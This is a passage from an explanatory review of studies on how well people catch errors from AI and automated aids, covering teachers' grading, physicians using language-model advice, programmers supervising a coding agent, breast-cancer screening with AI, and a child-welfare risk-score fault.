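This doesn't show that sceptics make better reviewers everywhere. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so rejecting every figure would have been right 57% of the time, and accepting every figure 43% of the time. If only 5% of figures were wrong, rejecting them all would be right 5% of the time. Beck and colleagues also could only measure attitudes, not assign them, so something else about the sceptical workers could explain their results.

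A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, though it may have been too small or too hard to win. It also made no meaningful difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. The second result seems to conflict with the spacecraft experiment, in which students who had seen an aid fail went on checking it. But Beck and colleagues mention no feedback on the early answers, so workers who missed the first errors probably had no reason to become more careful.

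The workers also spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so the time per screen would not have shown a manager where the errors were. The students who caught the spacecraft aid's wrong diagnosis, by contrast, had slowed down when the readings contradicted it.

### Grades that are too harsh or too lenient

Errors of the same size can also have different effects depending on their direction. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The grade supposedly came from either a colleague or an AI system.

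In the harsh version, four of the five answers were right, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair grade was 2. The proposed grade of 5 was therefore three points too low or three too high. Each teacher then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would score 3, and one who gave the fair grade would score 0.

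| Proposed grade | Average distance, colleague's grade | Average distance, AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 5, when 8 was fair | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5, when 2 was fair | 1.93 | 1.81 |

This average doesn't show what share of teachers caught the error. A distance of 1.5 could mean that half of the teachers kept the 5 and half gave the fair grade, or that every teacher gave a grade halfway between the two.

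The AI label made teachers correct harsh grades less. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the effect at 0.30 points, or 22% of the average distance for a colleague's grade. The unadjusted difference in the table is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

For lenient grades, the label had no statistically significant effect. That doesn't rule one out, because the margin of error ran from a reduction of 0.63 points to an increase of 0.41, which includes the effect found for harsh grades. An analysis of both versions together gives better evidence that the direction of the error matters, because the label's effect differed significantly between them.

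Teachers ended up closer to the fair grade when the AI had been too harsh (1.58 points away) than when it had been too lenient (1.81). They may have been reluctant to give anyone a 2, whether the AI or a colleague had proposed the 5. However, teachers corrected harsh errors less well when the grades were labelled as an AI's than when the same errors came from a colleague.

Goulas and colleagues think that teachers let harsh AI grades stand because they saw the AI as able and responsible. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader's qualities only after giving their own grade, so the ratings may partly be a way of justifying that grade. They also rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both versions, which makes it unlikely that they were deferring to a grader they thought more competent.

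The teachers could easily work out the fair grade from the list of right and wrong answers, yet on average they removed at most about half of the error. Some may have disagreed that four right answers out of five must earn an 8. In written comments, teachers said, for example, that grades should allow for illness or learning difficulties. The results held when the researchers moved the fair grade up or down by a point, but reviewers will not catch close to 100% of errors if they don't accept the reference as final.

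### Medical advice with supporting sources

The teachers' list was independent of the proposed grade. Chatbot advice often comes with sources that the chatbot itself selected, and these can make a wrong answer more convincing.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also rated whether each source cited by the model supported its answer. The table compares answers with and without at least one supporting source:

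| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physicians resisted incorrect advice | 92% | 35% |

Physicians followed both correct and incorrect advice more often when they thought a source supported it. Without a supporting source, they followed correct advice 34% of the time and incorrect advice 8% of the time, a gap of 26 percentage points. With one, the rates were 77% and 65%, a gap of 12 points, so they seemed worse at telling good advice from bad.

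This comparison doesn't prove that the sources caused the mistakes, since the two kinds of answer may have come from different kinds of question. A wrong answer that a real publication seems to support may be hard for anyone to catch. But the comparison still shows why a reference needs to be independent, which most of the displays on the *Royal Majesty* were not.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how much wrong advice harms physicians' diagnoses. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

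Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the score weights all six cases equally and the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, scores in those three were about 28 points lower.

As with the teachers' grades, the score does not measure how often physicians caught errors. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each one, and for sensible next steps. Their leading diagnosis carried the most points, and a reasonable alternative to the best answer earned half of those. A physician could accept part of a flawed recommendation and still score fairly well.

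Some physicians may also have avoided the errors by never seeing them rather than by catching them. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The harm to physicians who read the flawed advice was therefore probably greater than the average for the whole group.

The trial provides little evidence about which errors did the most damage. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry record, describes the errors only as subtle, clinically significant and identifiable by trained doctors. A wrong leading diagnosis and a misread test result could both fit that description. A physician might notice the misread result by looking back at the case but need specialist knowledge to notice the wrong diagnosis.

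### Programs that pass their checks

Unlike the emissions figures, grades and medical cases, a program may have a fault that shows up only for certain inputs, which the reviewer has to think of. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this. They had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python supervise a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs by itself.

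Each participant completed six short tasks. In two, the agent's program was correct. In two others, it had a silent defect, meaning that it broke one of the written requirements but still passed the automatic checks. In the other two, it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail. Participants couldn't hand in a program until it passed, and the researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

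Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, participants fixed 28, or 39%. The rate varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Report the status of each machine | Keeps the first reading listed, even if a later one exists | 4 of 12 |
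| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a person's first listed request, even if another was earlier | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

All six defects are silent errors, and participants in every task had the requirements to check against, but catch rates ranged from 8% to 75%. Perhaps people readily think of refunds when they think about bills, whereas few wonder what happens when one class ends just as the next begins. About 12 people faced each defect, so the middle of the ranking is uncertain, but the difference between 1 catch and 9 is hard to attribute to chance.

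People who missed a defect still rated their confidence in their program at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases. Average confidence was similar for every task, from 3.83 to 4.50, so it would not have helped anyone choose which programs to check again.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person got towards fixing the silent defect:

| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
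| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Another two participants fixed the defect without going through all these stages.

Almost everyone did some extra checking. More people failed at the next stage than at any other, because many only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In the billing task, rerunning the example might not have exposed the missing refunds, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero.

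When people produced evidence of the defect, they went on to fix it in 26 of 35 cases (74%). In five cases they saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant, like the students who opened the nitrogen reading without taking it in. Helping people design a good test might therefore do more than reminding them to check. But people who think of good tests are probably better programmers to begin with, so giving everyone the same tests might not produce a 74% success rate.

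Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### What people look at

Interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues conducted before the experiment help explain why so many checks were too general. The 12 interviewees regularly used AI for programming, writing and other work. Several judged an agent's work by whether the result seemed to run. One checked a few functions and moved on without reading the code, and another paid little attention to what the agent was doing "unless it is not working".

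Anyone can see whether a program runs, but an ordinary run doesn't show how it will treat two records that arrive in the wrong order, so a user who waits for the program to stop working may never find out. Two participants in the main experiment had used the program successfully. One assumed that the code was correct because the tests had passed. The other noticed that the supplied example didn't test upper- and lower-case letters, tested them, and found the defect.

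The interviews suggest that people often check less on purpose, for example when they are short of time or when little depends on the result, though they can't show how common each habit is. One programmer in the experiment said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The 39% may therefore have been higher if the same people had been working on software that handles real payments.

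Participants also improved during the session. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them which of their programs had worked. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half, but their checks more often targeted the right risks, and they understood the results better. Practice may explain some of this improvement, since no comparison group continued without seeing its results. One participant also concluded that the tasks might contain traps, a guess people would be less likely to make at work.

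### Adding an outward sign

Reviewers can catch an error easily when something signals it, when they have a reference to compare it with, or when they know enough to recognise it. The emissions experiment gives the clearest comparison of the last two. The same people had a table and a set of rules for every figure, and they did far better when they only had to find the right cell than when they had to understand the definitions. In that experiment at least, a reference was of limited use to people who didn't know how to apply it.

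The effect of a visible sign of an error is harder to isolate. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the obvious defects, which made the checks fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem. But participants needed a passing result to finish, so they could hardly ignore the failure. The obvious defects were also much cruder than the silent ones. Most made the program return nothing or an empty result, which anyone would notice after running it once. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many of the silent defects people would have fixed if a warning had drawn attention to them.

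Dissanayake and colleagues tentatively suggest that a visible failure also makes people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between.

This finding is tentative because the 11 cases come from only six people and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the difference in fix rates remained after adjusting for difficulty. People fixed about 39% of silent defects that came before the obvious one and 40% of those that came after it. If a failure briefly made people more careful and the effect then wore off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%. It fell to 9%, which suggests that chance, or something about those six people, played a part.

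A second trial with physicians is a better test of outward signs, because it kept the errors the same and varied the warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light colour and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models.

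Physicians who saw these signs scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general information about accuracy. It also reports only one score for diagnostic reasoning, so it's unclear whether the signs helped physicians reject bad advice, accept good advice or both.

The traffic light can only warn of errors that the other models detect. Language models may well make some of the same mistakes, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. If all four models made the same error, the light would be green, and a physician might check the advice less carefully than if there were no light. A hospital using such a system would therefore need separate catch rates for wrong advice that triggers a warning and wrong advice that gets a green light.

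## Medical screening and alerts: reader studies and routine use

A radiologist checking a computer's opinion of a mammogram can look at the same images the computer analysed, but may not learn for years whether a woman they sent home had cancer. Reader studies avoid this wait by asking clinicians to judge images whose outcomes researchers already know, including some that the computer got wrong. Studies of routine use record what clinicians do with real patients, and the correct diagnosis for many of those patients remains unknown.

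### Cancers the computer left unmarked

A British trial gave 50 film readers a tool that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and found no significant effect on their average performance. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the tool had missed, too few to show how people respond to a miss. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore put together 60 new cases, half of them cancers, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Of the 30 cancer cases, the tool had marked the cancer in ten, only harmless areas in eleven and nothing in nine.

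Twenty readers judged the cases with the tool's marks and did surprisingly badly. To find out whether the cases were just hard, the researchers then gave them to 19 other readers without the marks. These are the shares of correct decisions:

| Case | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, only harmless areas marked | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, nothing marked | 21% | 46% |
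| No cancer, something marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, nothing marked | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. If those six are excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the tool and 54% without it.

Readers with the tool were less inclined to recall anyone, including women whose cancers it had marked correctly. In signal detection terms, their threshold for recall was roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations higher in four rows of the table, and about 0.7 higher for unmarked cancers. If the threshold for unmarked cancers had risen only as much as in the other rows, readers would have recalled about a third of them instead of 21%. By this rough estimate, general reluctance explains about half of the drop and the missing marks explain the rest. The tool may not have caused the reluctance, because the researchers couldn't assign readers at random,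 and 12 of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it.

Some readers didn't notice how much worse the tool did than in the earlier trial. It missed about 30% of the cancers in that trial and two-thirds in this study. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same share as before, and five found its marks more useful than before.

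When readers miss cancers that the tool didn't mark, people usually call it complacency, but Alberdi and colleagues argue in their 2009 review that the word covers several different causes. A reader may search an unmarked image less thoroughly. A reader may also find a doubtful spot and take the missing mark as evidence that it is harmless, although the tool's makers designed it only to point out places to check, not to diagnose them. Or a reader may want stronger evidence before recalling a woman whose images have no marks. That can be sensible with a sensitive tool, because its marks lead to extra recalls and a screening programme can handle only so many. Even a reader who distrusts the tool may search less, because dismissing its false marks takes time.

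The right remedy depends on the cause. Requiring readers to record a decision before seeing any marks, much as Kunar recommends based on experiments with students, might stop them from cutting their search short. It wouldn't help readers who had already raised their threshold because they expected the tool to catch whatever they let through.

### When the same readers face misses and false alarms

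More recent studies measure the same people with and without AI, which avoids comparing unequal groups. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's breast screening service judged 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with commercial AI software. The software missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. On the cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software.

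Readers made slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases (0.44 compared with 0.47). That difference seems too small to explain a fall of 32 points, so many of them probably looked about as hard as before but interpreted what they saw differently. But the rate doesn't measure whether they looked at the tumour itself.

Readers did better with the AI on the false alarms, correctly clearing 39% of these cases compared with 21% without it. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests why. The software put three marks on a healthy woman's mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when working alone, but two did so with the AI. The study counts this as a false alarm because the software displays any region that scores 10 or more. A score of 10 may have reassured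 a reader who was already worried about the image.

The opposite happened with chest X-rays. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed radiologists 90 images, first alone and then in three further sessions with a label of "normal" or "abnormal" from a fictitious AI. The label was wrong for four cancers and eight images without cancer. The table sets the results beside those from mammography, with a range where the researchers tried several ways of presenting the label:

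| The computer's error | Readers right without it | Readers right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer left unmarked (Alberdi and colleagues) | 46% | 21% |
| Cancer missed (Taib and colleagues) | 71% | 39% |
| Cancer labelled "normal" (Bernstein and colleagues) | 97% | 67–79% |
| Mark on images without cancer (Alberdi and colleagues) | 87% | 92% |
| Mark on images without cancer (Taib and colleagues) | 21% | 39% |
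| No cancer, labelled "abnormal" (Bernstein and colleagues) | 49% | 14–20% |

The computer's misses made readers perform worse in all three studies, but its false alarms did so only in the last. This may be because an alarm from the fictitious AI was an assessment of the whole patient. The older mammography tool put about two marks on an average case, so a single mark gave readers very little information.

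The X-ray study also shows that a catch rate can mislead without an unaided comparison. The radiologists caught at least two-thirds of the AI's misses and at most a fifth of its false alarms, the reverse of the letter-search results. Working alone, they had been right about 97% of those cancers but only 49% of those cancer-free images. The AI's labels lowered their accuracy by 18 to 30 percentage points on the cancers and 29 to 35 on the cancer-free images. Most of the gap in catch rates therefore comes from which images the researchers chose, rather than from radiologists being especially gullible about false alarms.

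These numbers are small because Bernstein and colleagues analysed only five radiologists, after a sixth saw through the cover story, and four cancers give 20 decisions per session. Radiologists missed fewer cancers when the AI drew a box around suspicious areas on the images it called abnormal (21%, against 33% without boxes). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort, which radiologists could then spend on the other images. The session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement.

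The researchers deliberately selected or invented the errors in these studies, so the results don't show that AI makes radiologists worse overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers distinguished cancers from healthy cases better on average with AI than without it.

### Experience and second readers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether experience protects people from this bias. They had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

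| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

All three groups disagreed with about a fifth of the right suggestions, so the very experienced radiologists did better because they were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, not because they disagreed indiscriminately. Even so, they gave the correct rating for fewer than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion.

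The last column slightly understates the catch rate, because a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category. It also can't measure how much the AI misled people, which would require ratings of the same mammograms by radiologists who saw no suggestion.

In many screening programmes a second radiologist reads every mammogram, which gives another chance to catch an error. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four second readers the annotations of a first reader, either an AI or one of five radiologists. Their results, with both sorts of first reader combined and each breast counted separately, fill all four cells of the table of catches and overrides:

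| First reader's decision | Number | Overturned by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| False alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Cancer correctly reported | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Correctly cleared | 998 | 55 (6%) |

The pooled catch rate is 48%, almost the same as the rate for false alarms, because false alarms far outnumbered misses. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. This gap is bigger than the one between the catch rates for false alarms and misses.

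Second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI than an equally wrong one from a radiologist, mainly because they corrected more of the AI's false alarms. They also made more corrections when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person. In the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues, by contrast, it made no difference whether participants were told that a label came from a computer or a human. Radiologists may have more definite ideas about what screening AI gets wrong. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the AI, although the finding that second readers distrust it does not favor the company's product.

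### Overruling a "normal" label

The largest study of routine use, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between 2021 and 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each woman's images. If either radiologist found something suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The AI labelled the least suspicious examinations, 57% of the total, as "normal". Each radiologist chose, case by case, whether to use the viewing software that showed the AI's results.

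| Examinations the AI classed as normal | At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | Neither did |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to the consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |

Radiologists objected to "normal" examinations about as often in both groups, but they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 of these examinations with the AI viewer and 2.3 without it. At the higher rate, radiologists using the viewer would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20.

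We would expect this pattern if the label made radiologists overlook cancers, as in the reader studies. They also read labelled examinations faster, in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for examinations on which the AI gave no opinion. But the evidence is weak, because the difference in cancer detection is only borderline significant and the groups weren't comparable. Radiologists could already see the label in the list of waiting cases, and some read the "normal" cases in the AI viewer and then switched software for the rest. If someone noticed an odd shadow in a "normal" case and switched to a viewer with better zoom, any cancer found would count towards the group without AI.

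When radiologists overruled the "normal" label, they were rarely right. Of the 1,905 women they recalled, 1,885 had no diagnosed cancer, which is about 94 needless recalls for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" examinations, the recall rate would have been 15% lower than without AI, and the cancer detection rate would have been 16.7% higher, compared with 17.6% higher in the actual study.

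### Overruling a warning

The AI in PRAIM also had a "safety net". If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the software showed a warning and marked the area. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

Radiologists rejected the other 52% of the warnings, 1,156 in all, and nobody yet knows how many of these were false. If 1% of the rejected warnings concerned real cancers, radiologists accepted about 94% of the true warnings, but if 10% did, they accepted only 64%. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow these women for two to three years.

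The catch rate for false alarms also depends on the stage at which it is measured. If every rejected warning was false, and none of those women came back for tests because of the other radiologist, then 2,029 warnings were false. The first radiologist dismissed 57% of them, and 83% had been dismissed by the end of the consensus conference.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from another German programme. Two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing the AI's scores, and any examination with the highest AI score also went to the consensus conference. 861 examinations went there only because of their AI score. The conference recalled 149 of these women, and ten had cancer. If we again assume that the women it didn't recall were healthy, the conference stopped 84% of the false alarms.

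Radiologists in Stockholm recalled a smaller share of the women flagged only by AI than in Lehnen's programme, where 17% of such cases led to a recall. Their trial, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI as a third reader for about 55,000 women. The trade publication DOTmed reports that consensus discussion led to a recall for 4.6% of the examinations flagged by the AI alone, 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone and 57.2% of those flagged by two radiologists.

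According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, recalls started by the AI were 85% more likely to reveal cancer than those started by one radiologist. This suggests that the Stockholm radiologists, who dismissed many of the AI's flags, wanted stronger evidence before acting on the AI's opinion than on a colleague's, and may have sent home some women whom the AI had correctly flagged. It isn't proof, because the AI's flags could have been a mixture of very obvious cancers and very obvious mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to follow up the women who were not recalled.

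Drug-safety alerts pose the same problem of interpretation. Prescribing software shows an alert when, for example, a new drug duplicates one the patient already takes or the dose looks too high for someone with weak kidneys. A record that a doctor overrode the alert doesn't show whether the doctor caught a false alarm or ignored a true one, so someone has to read the patient's notes and judge whether the override was appropriate. Suppose doctors override 80 of every 100 alerts of each type, and experts consider 76 of the 80 overrides appropriate for duplicate drugs but only 16 of the 80 for kidney doses. Pooling the two types gives 58% appropriate overrides, which is far from the actual figure for either duplicate drugs (95%) or kidney doses (20%). The alert log also omits dangerous prescriptions that triggered no alert.

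### Cancers that appear later

In Lehnen's programme, the AI gave 13 of the 115 detected cancers a score below the highest, and the radiologists found all 13. By that count, people caught 100% of the AI's misses, and two readers plus AI had a sensitivity of 100%. Both figures had to be 100%, because a cancer that everyone missed would not be among the 115.

Lehnen and colleagues cite national figures that allow a rough correction. German screening detected about 70% of cancers in 2011–2016. If the 105 cancers that the two radiologists found were also 70% of the total, there were 150, and both the radiologists and the AI missed 35. People would then have caught 13 of the AI's 48 misses, or 27%. The national figures may not fit this programme, but the drop from 100% to 27% shows how much the catch rate depends on cancers that routine records don't contain.

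Norwegian data allow a better estimate, because they include interval cancers, which women discover between a clear screening result and the next appointment. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied an AI to old examinations. The 70% it scored as least suspicious contained 107 cancers radiologists had found at screening and 625 interval cancers. If the AI had labelled that 70% "normal", it would have missed 732 cancers, of which the radiologists had caught 107, or 15%.

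That is too harsh, since some interval cancers weren't visible at screening or hadn't yet developed. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 31%. Applying that share to the Norwegian data leaves about 194 cancers that radiologists could have caught but didn't, and raises the catch rate to 36%.

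Whether a cancer counts as visible is also a matter of judgement. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers and called 17% of them clear misses. Another 22% had shown slight but significant signs. The Norwegian catch rate would be about 50% if only clear misses count as visible, and about 30% if cancers with slight signs count too. All of these estimates are probably somewhat low, because cancers that an AI gives a low score are likely to be harder to see than the average interval cancer. But the Norwegian radiologists worked without the AI, and they might have missed more cancers if they had seen a "normal" label.

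Measured performance falls for both human readers and AI when studies include cancers found during follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), which covers 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, reports a sensitivity of 44% for the first human reader and 54% for Google's AI. The average reader in Lehnen's study had a sensitivity of 77%, measured only against cancers found at screening. The screening programmes differ in other ways, but most of the gap between the human readers probably comes from which cancers the researchers counted.

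People and machines also miss some of the same tumours, as the models of dependent failure predict. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) includes 18 interval cancers in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. Radiologists had missed all 18 at screening, and the AI did not mark the correct location in 15.

A randomised trial can partly solve this problem by comparing the number of interval cancers in each group. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). This is good evidence that the AI did not increase the number of missed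 cancers overall. It doesn't show how often radiologists caught the AI's misses, because the number of interval cancers could be low either because the AI rarely missed cancers or because radiologists often corrected it.

### Why tests and routine use differ

Reader studies and routine records suggest similar conclusions about misses, though the records are much less conclusive. They seem to disagree about false alarms, since the radiologists in the X-ray study accepted more than 80% of false "abnormal" labels, while screening programmes stopped more than 80% of false alarms before they led to a recall.

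Part of the disagreement arises because most reader studies stop at the first person's answer, while routine screening involves further steps. In PRAIM, individual radiologists accepted almost half of the warnings, but the consensus conference then recalled only half of those women. Having a second radiologist can also help when the AI misses a cancer. In 59% of the PRAIM examinations counted as AI-supported, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, so the other could still find the cancer without having relied on the AI's label.

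Cancer was also much rarer in PRAIM than in Bernstein's study, where half of the X-rays showed cancer and an "abnormal" label was usually right. In PRAIM, screening found cancer in about six women in 1,000, and about nine in 100 safety-net warnings led to a diagnosis. A radiologist who knows this has good reason to doubt a warning. The AI's misses should also be harder to catch when cancer is rare, as other rare targets are. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that even if AI removed half of the cases from a screening list, the share with cancer would rise only from about 0.4% to 0.8%. Reader studies with many cancers may therefore overstate how many of an AI's misses radiologists would catch at work.

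Errors by the computer are also rarer in practice, which could have the opposite effect. The tool had missed two-thirds of the cancers in the study by Alberdi and colleagues, and the readers had learned from earlier sessions to expect far fewer misses. Someone who relies on a tool with a good record will do badly in a test like that one, even though they do well on most days.

The effect of higher stakes is harder to predict, because a radiologist at work may search more carefully, knowing that a mistake could be fatal, but may also worry about having to explain a disagreement with the computer. In Bernstein's study, radiologists accepted 86% of the false alarms when they believed the AI's opinion would stay in the patient's file, and 80.5% when they believed the hospital would delete it.

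## Child welfare, policing and content moderation in routine use

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how often staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, went along with wrong risk scores. A technical fault had made some of their computer's scores wrong. The staff were deciding real cases at the time, unlike radiologists in reader studies, who judged cases chosen by researchers.

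People call the hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, and its staff decide whether a social worker should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that used public records to score cases from 1 to 20 on the risk that a child would be the subject of another call or have to leave home. If the score for having to leave home was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

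### Risk scores that were too high or too low

Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so part of a family's history could be missing from the calculation. The researchers later recalculated the scores from the correct records. Most of the scores staff had seen were right or nearly right, but some were many points off. Cases with the same displayed score therefore had different correct scores, which created a natural experiment. If staff had followed the displayed score blindly, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score equally often.

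| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15, which was too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, which was right or too high | about 30% |
| Mandatory flag, right or wrong | 66% |
| Mandatory flag that was a mistake | 57% |

When a score in this range was too low, staff followed it and closed the case about 40% of the time, compared with about 70% for other cases with the same score. They followed 57% of the mistaken flags, nine percentage points less than for flags in general. That difference could easily be chance, because *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up on the same fault, counted only 41 cases with a mistaken flag.

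If a score that is too low is treated as a miss and a mistaken flag as a false alarm, the staff seem to have been better at catching misses. One possible reason is that they had to persuade a supervisor in order to reject a flag. Public officials don't always show this pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations for violent offences and to discount mistakenly harsh ones.

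These percentages only approximate catch rates, because the recalculated score is what the tool should have shown but may still be wrong about the child, and staff could properly weigh other things, such as a recent investigation. The results of investigations give some support to the staff's decisions. When the tool had shown a score of 11–15 that was too low, more than half of the investigations led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% for other cases with that score. Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the cases that staff closed, or yet knows how many of the warnings that radiologists rejected were true.

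The staff had the caller's account and could look up the family in the county's records, where the history was still correct. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped.

Staff may have corrected for the fault without noticing it. Someone who judged each case from the call and the records, without looking at the score, would also investigate more of the cases with scores that were too low. Among cases that should have been flagged, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. But they didn't ignore the tool completely, because the share of these high-risk cases they investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. Staff could therefore correct many of a tool's errors without their organisation learning that it was broken.

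The errors also weren't random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict their size from other facts about the case. Staff investigated cases whose scores were too low more often than correctly scored cases with the same calculated risk, and those investigations led to services more often. The children in the underscored cases were probably in more danger than even the correct score indicated, which would have made these errors easier to catch than random ones.

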